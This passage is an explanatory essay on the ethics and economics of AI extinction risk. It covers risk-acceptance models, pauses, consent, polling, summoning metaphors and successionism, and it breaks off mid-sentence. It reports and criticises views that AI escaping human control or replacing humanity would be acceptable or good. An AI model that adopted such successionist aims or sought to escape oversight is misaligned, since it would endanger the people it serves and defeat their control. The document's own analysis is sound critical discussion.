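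AI has so far delivered more in mathematics and programming than in medicine. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. But Jasmine Sun told Qureshi in June that the public keeps asking, "Where is the cancer cure?" New drugs need years of clinical trials, so the lack of a cure is only weak evidence against Amodei's forecast.

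The wealth has not reached most people either. Amodei wrote in January that AI's productivity was not yet responsible for much of America's economic growth. He attributed the growth from data centres to investors' expectations of what AI would do later.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Suppose AI would either make everyone ten times richer or kill everyone. To compare the two outcomes, let being dead be worth 0 and a year of life at today's average American standard of living be worth 6. Call today's consumption 1, and let *u*(*c*) be the value of a year of life at consumption *c*. If the risk of death is *x*, the gamble is worth taking when

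(1 − *x*) × *u*(10) > *u*(1).

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − *u*(1)/*u*(10).

The figure of 6 comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023). Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that US studies typically put on preventing the death of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year. A person with these values would accept about a 1-in-600 risk of death to become 1% richer for life.

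It is harder to say how much a person gains from becoming ten times richer, because extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. Economists use a number called risk aversion to measure how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as wealth grows. At a risk aversion of 1, which gives logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount to the value of life. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

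| Risk aversion | Value of a year of life, *u*(*c*) | Highest acceptable risk for ten times the wealth | Highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln *c* | 28% | Anything short of certain death |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 8% | 8% |

At a risk aversion of 2, a year of life can never be worth more than 7, however rich a person becomes. Someone who already has 6 can gain at most 1, and should not risk more than a seventh of their remaining life to gain it. Tenfold wealth already raises the value to 6.9, so having everything Musk describes would add at most another 0.1.

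Nobody can observe how people would value unlimited wealth, so no experiment will settle which row is right. Jones points out that economists mostly use risk aversion values above 1, and he finds the top row unappealing because it implies people would accept almost certain extinction for enough money. Musk has put the risk at 10% to 20%. At a risk aversion of 2, tenfold wealth would justify a 10% risk, but no amount of wealth would justify a 20% risk.

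In this calculation, the acceptable risk also differs greatly between rich and poor people. At a risk aversion of 2, someone living on half the average consumption could accept a risk of up to 29% for unlimited wealth, while someone consuming a hundred times the average should accept no more than 0.14%. By this reasoning, a billionaire has almost no selfish reason to gamble on abundance unless he hopes AI will give him something money can't already buy.

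### Why longer life counts for more

In Jones's first model, AI makes people 10% richer for every year they use it, but each year also carries a 1% risk of extinction. At first, a year of life is worth six times a person's annual consumption, so the expected loss from a 1% risk is 6% of consumption. The gain from growth is 10%, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. They should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

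If the AI carried a 1% annual risk of extinction, people with logarithmic utility would run it for 40 years. They would face a one-in-three chance of extinction and become 55 times richer if they survived. With a risk aversion of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk. But if the annual risk were 2%, the expected loss would outweigh the benefit from the start, and nobody should switch the AI on even with logarithmic utility. Jones made up both annual risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to them.

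In the second model, all the danger comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculated the highest risk they should accept for three kinds of benefit.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited wealth at once | Growth of 10% a year and lifespans of 200 instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

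The limits for unlimited wealth are lower than the 14% and 8% in the simpler calculation because Jones assumes that the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. People who turn down the gamble still get richer, but more slowly, so they give up less. This assumption halves the limit at a risk aversion of 2 and cuts it to a third at 3.

Counting longer life as a benefit raises the highest extinction risk worth taking from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. A person who is already rich gets little from a second house, but a second century of life could be as good as the first. Extinction and ordinary death also both take away life, so a lower risk of one can directly offset a higher risk of the other. If future years counted as much as present ones, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%. Jones gives later years less weight,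 and on his assumptions the longer lifespan would justify a 25% risk even if AI made nobody richer.

So Amodei's promise is a much better reason to take a risk than Musk's. It is also harder to fulfil, because AI would have to slow ageing, not just cure a few diseases. Jones doesn't estimate how likely that is, but assumes the death rate is halved and works out what would follow. He published a version of the paper in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

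### Bostrom's operation

Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, has made the strongest case for accepting a large risk to build it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette stays safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day even without superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

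His simplest calculation assumes that the average person alive has 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would lengthen a person's expected life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people already have, the limit would be 33%.

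The 97% limit is based only on average years of life. Someone who accepted a 96% risk would probably die at once, in exchange for a 1-in-25 chance of living for fourteen centuries. Bostrom notes that few people would bet their remaining years on a coin toss in the hope of doubling them. He therefore also models people who value additional years less, or who care less about the distant future. If people discount the future by 3% a year, his medium assumption, the limit in the simple comparison falls from 97% to about 44%.

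Even 44% is far above the risk most AI leaders estimate. But Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, and says he has left future generations for later work.

### The option of waiting

Jones's models leave out the option of delaying AI until further research has made it safer, though he acknowledges that this might be best. Houlden's "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk" (2024) extended the first of these models to include a pause. A correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error that had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

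Bostrom's later models are about when to launch. In them, waiting is worthwhile as long as research reduces the danger faster than people die of other causes. There is no point in waiting if research makes little progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. Most of the delays he recommends last from a few months to a few years, although a very high starting risk can justify much longer ones.

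He expects the most useful safety research to happen once researchers can test the finished system directly. He therefore advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing before using it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That could support the companies' present speed, but only if they would actually pause at the end. A company that has just spent hundreds of billions of dollars and has a rival close behind may be unwilling to wait.

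Bostrom's models also seem to exaggerate the harm of a short delay. In them, everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence arrives. Suppose a launch today has an 80% chance of going well, and a year of research would raise that to 81%. With a 97.5% chance of surviving the year, a person would have a 79% chance of living to see a good outcome if the launch were delayed, so launching today would be slightly better for them.

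But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the people alive. The average person has 40 years left, but far fewer than one person in 40 dies each year because most deaths come in old age. At the real death rate, someone who waited would have about an 80.4% chance of living to see a good outcome, so waiting would be slightly better. In the first few years of a delay, existing people lose about a third as much as the models imply.

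Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom suggests that a government might exempt military work, or that development might move to less careful countries. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops at one level of capability and continues later. If its computing power stays the same and it learns nothing, the pause only prolongs people's exposure to the AI it already has. If its computing power keeps growing, a late pause increases the total risk, but an early one can reduce it because the laboratory spends less time on the dangerous later stages. This assumes that danger rises in proportion to speed. If it rises faster than that, the rush to catch up could make even an early pause harmful.

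### Who may take the risk for everyone?

Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who now campaigns on technology, said he had heard of a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies who made this kind of bet without any calculation. According to Harris's account, in a November 2025 podcast transcribed in Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes* (2025), the co-founder was faced with a 20% chance that everyone would die and an 80% chance of utopia, and said he would "clearly accelerate and go for the utopia".

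Harris did not name the man or claim to have been there. His host, Steven Bartlett, said a successful friend had told him almost the same thing about the founder of perhaps the biggest AI company. Both men may have heard about the same conversation, so Bartlett's account may not be independent confirmation. Musk said something similar in public in March 2024. After giving his usual estimate of the danger, he added that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario", according to The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity*.

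In Jones's models, a 20% risk is too high if the utopia consists only of wealth, unless utility is close to logarithmic. The same risk is acceptable if people would also live twice as long. Harris objected that "six people make that decision on behalf of 8 billion people".

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) develops this objection in more detail. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge with a family in the back. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing them all. AI could bring far greater benefits than saving five minutes, but it also endangers far more people, and its developers, unlike the driver, don't ask the people they put at risk.

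Bostrom's surgery comparison has the same weakness. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and the patient is already ill. Launching superintelligence would be more like operating on everyone in the world, including healthy children and people who had refused.

Some people would have more reason than others to agree to the operation. Suppose it would give everyone 20 more years. Someone with five years left would gain life expectancy as long as the risk of death was below 80%. For someone with 65 years left, the risk would have to be below 24%. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people would generally gain from an earlier launch, while young and comfortable people would do better to wait. He argues that this is a reason to hurry if society should give priority to the worst off. But a policy that helps people on average can still be very bad for a healthy 15-year-old.

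Häggström accepts that requiring everybody's consent would be too strict, because one person could then veto any project that affects the whole world. Refusing to build AI would also impose a decision on people without their consent, and some of them would die of diseases that AI might have cured. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and Amodei, Häggström suggests that builders should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He also thinks that most people offered the bargain would refuse it with a swear word, because they care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives.

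Even people who agree on an acceptable level of risk can end up taking far more risk than they intended. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls this his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

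#### People who have not been born

Most of the people extinction would affect may not exist yet. Bostrom once estimated that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. If each of them counts as much as a person alive today, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion lives on average, which is more than the number of people now alive. Delaying superintelligence for a century would then be worthwhile even if nobody alive today lived to benefit from the technology. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified for this reason.

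One of the main disagreements in the ethics of extinction is whether people who may never be born should count. Some philosophers think an action can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and nobody suffers from never having been born. Others think it would be a huge loss if humanity had no future, even if nobody was left to miss it. Bostrom assumes the first view in his 2026 results, though he does not say it is correct.

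In Jones's model, giving the future more weight can either raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings unlimited wealth but not longer lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This second result depends on the benefit being permanent and available only by taking the risk. If people could get the same medicine fifty years later at a much lower risk, they would be foolish to accept a 90% chance of extinction to have it now.

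Häggström thinks the case for caution doesn't need to include future generations, because eight billion living people are reason enough to be careful. But the builders' own interests might make them less careful. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who want to survive should be willing to take more. A selfish person ignores future generations, and may be in a hurry because he hopes to be alive for the cures AGI might bring.

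### Do people want what the builders promise?

American opinion polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that a majority would not give the consent Häggström asks for. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In an October poll summarised in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good. In another poll that month, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

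In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, as its builders warn. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, and that they were hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs.

None of these polls measured whether people would accept the bargain itself, such as a 10% chance of extinction in return for a life twice as long. Many respondents may dislike AI because of data centres or job losses and might change their minds if it cured a relative. The polls also don't cover the rest of the world, where many people are poorer than Americans and so, according to Jones's model, would have more reason to gamble.

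Sun told Qureshi that her acquaintances in AI research were excited about a universal basic income and endless leisure. But a basic income polls very badly, because most Americans want a job, even if they would like shorter hours. Many people don't want to live forever either. Sun cited polling by Blue Rose Research that found medical and scientific advances are among the most popular things AI could bring. So the public seems to want the cures that Amodei promises much more than the life without work that Musk describes. Sun thinks people in the industry don't notice this because they mostly talk to one another.

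### How promises commit the people who make them

Promises of abundance may keep AI development going even if nobody has weighed them against the risk. Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher, studied other new technologies and described in his 1993 book *Promising Technology* how a promise can gradually turn into an obligation. Engineers say a technology could do something useful. Funders give them money because of the promise, and competitors start similar projects to avoid missing out. The engineers then have to deliver what they had only said was possible, and stopping would look like failure.

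In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Borup, Brown and colleagues brought together research of this kind and argued that expectations attract investment, give people roles and help to create the future they describe. In the computer industry, for example, Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Manufacturers planned their research to keep up because they assumed their competitors would do the same, which helped the prediction come true.

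Spending on AI fits this description well. Amodei's remark about investors' expectations implies that much of the money now going into data centres depends on benefits that have not arrived. A company that has borrowed against those benefits can't easily announce that it would be safer to wait ten years for them. Harris similarly said that when builders and investors all believe AI is inevitable, their belief helps make it so.

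A promise that attracts money may still be true. Moore's was largely right, but others have attracted support and then disappointed people. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used the phrase "too cheap to meter" about electricity, and households still pay for metered electricity. Altman used the same phrase in 2025, when he wrote that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was within reach.

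This theory also doesn't require the builders to be cynical. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements sound more like sales pitches than serious thought, but a person can raise money with a promise and believe it completely. Altman has become more hopeful since 2015, when he did not consider a good outcome the default. By 2025, after many billions of dollars of investment, he was predicting abundance within a decade. The need to raise money may have encouraged his optimism, but AI had also improved enormously, which would have been a good reason to expect more from it.

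## Why do people describe building AI as summoning something?

Some builders and critics of AI describe it as a being that people are calling up, like a spirit or a demon, without knowing quite what will arrive. Promises of cures and cheap intelligence, by contrast, make it sound like a tool. People may talk of summoning to describe how engineers make AI models, to accuse those engineers of recklessness, or to express a longing to meet a mind greater than any human's. A few people would welcome such a mind as humanity's replacement.

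### From Goethe's broom to Karpathy's ghosts

In 1797 Goethe wrote "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a poem about a young man who tries out a spell while his master is away. He orders a broom to fetch water, then finds that he has forgotten the word to stop it. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves get up and go on fetching. The house floods until the master comes home. Claremont Review of Books' *The Spirits I Have Summoned, I Cannot Banish Now!* (2023) takes its title from the apprentice's cry for help. The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the poem to learning machines in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*

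At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium in October 2014, 14 months before he co-founded OpenAI, Elon Musk compared AI research to summoning a demon. An audience member had asked whether he planned to go into AI. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he answered that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that he increasingly favoured some regulatory oversight. He then recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and said that it "doesn't work out".

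The image became more common in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat wrote about a "return of the magicians" and compared interest in AI with interest in UFOs and the hallucinogen DMT. He thought all three expressed an ancient wish to find or invent "some sort of nonhuman consciousness" that could help people make leaps they couldn't make alone, as in tales of binding a djinn or creating a golem. Livingston (2023), in *New Technologies, Old Attitudes*, pointed out that Douthat had not mentioned how badly these bargains turn out for the humans.

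A week later, Klein (2023), in *This Changes Everything*, applied Douthat's idea to the AI developers he had been meeting since moving to the San Francisco area in 2018. He was surprised by how freely they talked about the danger. "They believe they might summon demons," he wrote. "They are calling anyway." Later that month, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the same newspaper that "we have summoned an alien intelligence". Creative Good's *Is AI a demon or what* quotes that line and calls their article one of the more ridiculous the Creative Good writer had seen in a while.

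Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used the image without alarm. In an October 2025 blog post quoted in lnebres's *speaking with ghosts*, he wrote that research on large language models was about "summoning ghosts", not building animals.

### What the image gets right about training

The summoning metaphor reflects a real difference between AI and most other machines. Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, illustrate it with face recognition. Researchers train a network on a huge number of photographs without defining an eye or a nose for it, and it comes to respond to patterns in the pixels, then to patterns among those patterns. The finished network may recognise faces accurately without using features a person would find meaningful. Stuart Russell said in a 2018 interview that the success of such methods was to a large extent "still a kind of magic", because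 nobody could explain why they worked so well.

Andrej Karpathy calls language models ghosts. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he contrasted them with a zebra, which can run after its mother minutes after birth because evolution has built the ability in. A language model gets its abilities by imitating text that people have put on the internet, so Karpathy called models "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". He thought further training might make them more like animals, but that they might also become stranger.

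Calling AI a demon or an alien implies that it comes from somewhere else and that its wishes may have nothing to do with ours, while calling it a ghost implies that it is what remains of people. If Karpathy's comparison to a ghost is right, a model may still surprise engineers, but many of its faults should be recognisably human, at least at first.

A demon is also malicious, whereas Altman in 2015 was more worried about a machine that didn't care about people either way. Goethe's broom is closer to that fear, because it floods the house without malice, by doing what the apprentice told it to do.

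All of these images exaggerate how little the builders know. Klein wrote that they "have no idea what will stumble through the portal", but companies choose the training data, reward some kinds of behaviour, and test a model before they release it. Particular abilities or faults often surprise them, but they know they will get a language model. Amodei's remark that engineers grow AI systems more than they build them is less dramatic and more accurate, because a plant breeder also knows roughly what will come up without designing each leaf.

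### The charge of recklessness

A man who draws a pentagram to summon a demon knows what demons do, so comparing AI developers to him is a harsher accusation than the usual comparison with an inventor who didn't foresee the consequences. The accusation fits people, including Musk, who say that AI might kill everyone and then build it.

Builders can answer that alignment research is an attempt to draw a better pentagram. In the stories, any such attempt is bound to fail, but stories are poor evidence about this. Livingston's observation that the bargains always go wrong mostly reflects what makes a good story. A tale in which the apprentice remembers the magic word would not have lasted two centuries.

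The better argument for the charge is that the builders say they don't yet know how to control a superintelligence, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic admitted in September 2026. Whatever usually happens in fiction, building one before learning how to control it means taking the same risk as the sorcerer's apprentice, who started a spell he didn't know how to stop.

### Wanting to meet a greater mind

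Klein often asked developers why they worked on AI if they thought a calamity was so possible. Their reasons varied, but when pressed, many answered in a way that sounded to him like the AI's own point of view. Many, though not all, felt "a responsibility to usher this new form of intelligence into the world".

Harris gave a more detailed account in the interview where he described the co-founder's 80/20 bet, The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). He read out a friend's summary of interviews with people at the very top of the AI companies. When the friend pressed them on why they were building AI, many fell back on determinism, then claimed that digital life would inevitably replace biological life, and finally that this would be a good thing. The friend thought they were really driven by "an emotional desire to meet and speak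 to the most intelligent entity" they had ever met, and that they had an "ego religious intuition that they'll somehow be a part of it". According to the friend, they found it thrilling to start a fire, and since they expected to die either way, they preferred to light it and see what happened.

Harris thinks this motive weakens the kind of fear that holds people back from nuclear war, where both sides know they would lose. He imagines the head of an AI company comparing three outcomes. If the AI obeys the executive and shares his values, he becomes something like an emperor. If it shares his values but escapes his control, it runs the world well without him. If it kills everyone, he may still take consolation in having created the "digital God" that replaced humanity.

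This is a stranger motive than status, because in the third outcome nobody would be left to admire him. It makes sense only if he values having played a part in cosmic history, or expects the AI to remember him. Few people would die for that, but someone who expects to die anyway, or believes that somebody else will create the AI if he doesn't, might find it comforting.

The evidence for the motive is weak. Harris did not name his friend or the people his friend had interviewed, and he read out the friend's interpretation of what they said, not their words. The host, Steven Bartlett, called it "the perfect description" of the private conversations, but had said earlier that he usually heard about such conversations secondhand. Klein's report is better evidence because he asked the developers himself. But his sources are also anonymous, and the report dates from early 2023, when far fewer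 people worked on frontier AI.

Both accounts also depend on what people said under pressure. Klein and Harris's friend both seem to have assumed that the last answer was the deepest. It may have been, since people often give respectable reasons first. But someone whose practical reasons have all been challenged may give a cosmic one simply because it is hard to argue with.

A wish to meet a superintelligence would explain some behaviour better than the other motives do. Someone with this wish would want superintelligence to arrive in his lifetime, so a long pause would upset him even if it cost him no money and no rival could overtake him. But the wish would not explain why he had to build the superintelligence himself. He could meet a competitor's just as well, unless he also wanted to help create it.

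### Successionism

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the dominant intelligence. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk in 2015 of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species, because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. The physicist Max Tegmark heard them argue at a party and described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Page thought digital life was the next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that letting it go free would almost certainly turn out well. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that it wouldn't destroy everything they cared about.

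Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on how machines learn from rewards, gave Patel a more systematic argument in September 2025. He said that humanity has no single government or shared view of how the world should be run, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concludes that AI, or humans enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed us, and suggests that people could think of these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

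The first part of this argument is a prediction, and it could be right even if the outcome would be terrible. It is also less certain than it sounds, since governments with no shared view of how to run the world still agreed to stop making CFCs. Even if AI succession is inevitable in the long run, that is no reason to hurry it. Anyone who welcomes AI successors therefore has to show that the world would be better with them in charge.

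#### The torch and the flame

In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. He told the audience, which included a Vox reporter, that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than consciousness, by which he meant the ability to have experiences and to matter morally. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thought that if AI could carry the flame much further, and feel bliss that no human could imagine, people should consider letting it.

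Part of this view is hard to dismiss. Most people think it is wrong to torture a dog, so they already accept that beings of other species matter. It would be odd to say an intelligent machine with feelings could never matter just because it was made of silicon.

But a more intelligent being is not necessarily a better one. Intelligence helps a being achieve its goals, whatever they are, and Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A skilled con man understands his victims' feelings and uses that understanding to rob them. Some philosophers believe that a sufficiently rational mind would discover moral truths, but it would still have to care about them. Musk was asking Page for a reason to expect that it would, and greater intelligence is not such a reason.

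Intelligence doesn't guarantee consciousness either. If the successor had no experiences, replacing humanity with it would put out the flame that Faggella wants to protect. Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness, so the people handing over the world might never know whether they had put the flame out.

The Vox writer also objects by asking "more valuable to whom?" In this view, nothing has value from the standpoint of the universe, and humans are valuable to humans, which gives people a good reason to look after themselves. This doesn't completely refute Faggella, because a conscious AI's life would be valuable to the AI in the same way. But he would still have to show that valuable newcomers may displace the people already here, since a family isn't entitled to take your house just because they would enjoy it more than you do.

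Not every successionist wants to maximise some cosmic quantity. A contributor to *Alignment and Succession*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, agrees that a theory has gone wrong if it implies that a cloud of gas is the best possible universe. But the writer can imagine people admiring a compassionate, poetic future version of Claude so much that they choose it as their descendant instead of having children. Nobody would have to die early, and people already choose not to have children. That makes this kind of succession harder to condemn than one that kills people, although it could also leave the planet without humans.

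#### How many people believe it

In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Jasmine Sun said she had met several people with views of this kind, whom she calls "successionist-lite". One man at a conference told her that everyone there was worried about what would happen to humans. He was more worried that humans would stay in charge, asking "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" Another influential person said on a walk that he was much more interested in what AIs would be doing with one another in 1,000 years than in what would happen to humans next year.

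Sun describes such views as niche and doesn't think most people at AI companies hold them. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, wondered whether it was all posturing and edgy humour. Sun said some of it might be, but she pays attention to jokes because they let people say things that are otherwise taboo.

Vox says that successionism is becoming highly influential and is not a fringe view. At the symposium, its reporter saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US policy. A researcher from a major AI company cheerfully told her that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans failing to survive, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

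However, attending the event doesn't prove agreement. Brad Carson, a former congressman, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", which suggests that Faggella doesn't think his own view is common.

Vox also links successionism to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Altman once told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me". But many people who like the slogan may only want faster growth and less regulation, and Altman's line reads like a joke and isn't about replacing humans. Sun's estimate therefore seems closer to the truth for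 the industry as a whole, though a minority could still matter if it included influential people.

### Objections to talking this way

The summoning metaphor reduces AI development to a single act, after which events are beyond anyone's control. It leaves out the data centres, power stations and thousands of employees that a frontier model needs, the board that approves the budget, and the months in which the company could change its plans.

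Campolo and Crawford think magical language also helps companies avoid responsibility. They use the term "enchanted determinism" for a way of talking that presents AI as too mysterious to explain but accurate enough to trust. For example, a company might sell a system that it says can read people's character from their faces. The claimed accuracy justifies using the system, and because it is supposedly too mysterious to explain, nobody has to explain its decisions to the people it harms. Campolo and Crawford argue that this language is most persuasive when the system performs well, so it is more than hype covering for a product that doesn't work. Damien P. Williams similarly argues in *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) that hype lets developers claim to have built something of great power "over which they have no responsibility or control".

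This objection is stronger against talk of magic in general than against the image of summoning, because in the stories the summoner is to blame. Readers of Goethe blame the apprentice for the flood, not the broom. A man who released a tiger in a school would also be responsible, even though tigers are unpredictable. Musk used the summoning image to ask for regulation. The image excuses a company only if people forget that someone did the summoning.

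The image of summoning can also flatter the people it accuses, because a reckless magician seems more impressive than a reckless manufacturer. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, compares AI's leaders with the alchemists who won the support of the emperor Rudolf II in Renaissance Prague and, like them, promised wealth, health and very long life. One of the alchemists, John Dee, tried to talk to angels through a medium while also planning the expansion of English power across the Atlantic. Farrell sees a similar mixture of magic, empire and self-interest in current AI politics.

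#### Is it a religion?

Some people have used religious language about AI literally. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church in the United States for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that humanity needed a new religion and that intelligent machines would be more spiritual than people. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the humanist chaplain Epstein recalls that his former teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi, used to say of God, "I never said there wouldn't be one in the future." Epstein finds deities, moral codes and threats of damnation in the technology industry's beliefs about AI.

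Scholars of religion disagree about what this language is for. Robert Geraci compared Kurzweil and others to the Jewish and Christian writers of the first two centuries AD who expected to leave their bodies behind for a purer existence. He suggested that religious promises helped researchers win public interest and perhaps funding. Schradle, in *In Algorithms We Trust*, doubts that money explains much, because Kurzweil and several others had already succeeded with more practical work. He instead compares their ideas to magic, because these thinkers hope to gain power over nature through methods they don't fully understand.

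None of these comparisons shows that the beliefs are false. Alchemists failed to make themselves live much longer, but whether AI can slow ageing is a question about biology. Amodei criticised some people who fear AI for thinking about it in a quasi-religious way, but resembling prophets of doom doesn't make them wrong either.

### Do these beliefs affect what people do?

Belief that AI would become immensely powerful has affected decisions. A fairly clear example is Luke Nosek's rescue of DeepMind, which had no product or business plan. Sun says Nosek thought AGI would be about the coolest invention ever, and almost nobody could have justified the bet on commercial grounds at the time.

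Page's relaxed attitude to AI succeeding humanity may also have led Musk, who opposed it, to create another competitor. Musk has said that the charge of speciesism helped persuade him to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He has an interest in presenting himself as humanity's defender, especially since he fell out with OpenAI, but the court records also show that the founders wanted someone other than Google to develop AGI.

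Governments have also acted on expectations about AI. Farrell says that prominent members of the Biden administration thought AI would soon be able to improve itself repeatedly. He concluded from off-the-record conversations that this belief was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, spoke publicly of AI's "potentially god-like powers". Fear that China might get a godlike AI first was enough to motivate these officials, even if they didn't want one themselves.

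Farrell also mentions a possible precedent in the sociologist Max Weber's argument that Calvinists worked hard and saved because they feared damnation, and so built up some of the capital for modern industry. He suggests that dreams of eternal life might similarly have persuaded people to fund models that otherwise looked too speculative and expensive, but adds "perhaps not". By 2026 AI companies had enough customers to attract investors who had no such dreams, so the beliefs probably mattered most at the beginning.

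There is much weaker evidence that people build AI because they long to meet it or want it to replace them. Vox notes that successionists think it wrong to restrain AI or even to align it with human values, but most AI companies try to do both. That would be hard to explain if successionists ran them. A company might do some of this work to satisfy customers and regulators, and a successionist on its staff could quietly give safety a low priority. But neither Sun nor Vox identifies a decision at a frontier company that someone made in order to hand the world to AI.

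## How do individuals justify their own part?

In a June 2025 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Elon Musk explained how he had gone from warning about AI to building it. He said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because "I don't want to make Terminator real". Then he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", so he could be a spectator or a participant, and he preferred to participate (Benzinga, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Works Closely With xAI*).

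Musk was using the replacement argument, which employees can use as well as founders. An engineer who dislikes what a company is doing can reason that somebody else would soon take the job. If so, staying does no extra harm, but that doesn't mean it does any good. The only reason Musk gave for joining in was that he preferred to. He also left out a third role, campaigning against the technology, which he took on himself when he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

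### When someone else really would do it

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will work much harder at it. Someone who cares only about consequences should tell George to take the job. Williams thought George might still be right to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

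George knows exactly who would replace him. A real employee has to guess. Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company. Researchers become slightly scarcer, so pay rises a little, which attracts some new people and persuades some employers to do without. In the standard model of a labour market, the total amount of work falls by a fraction *k* of one job:
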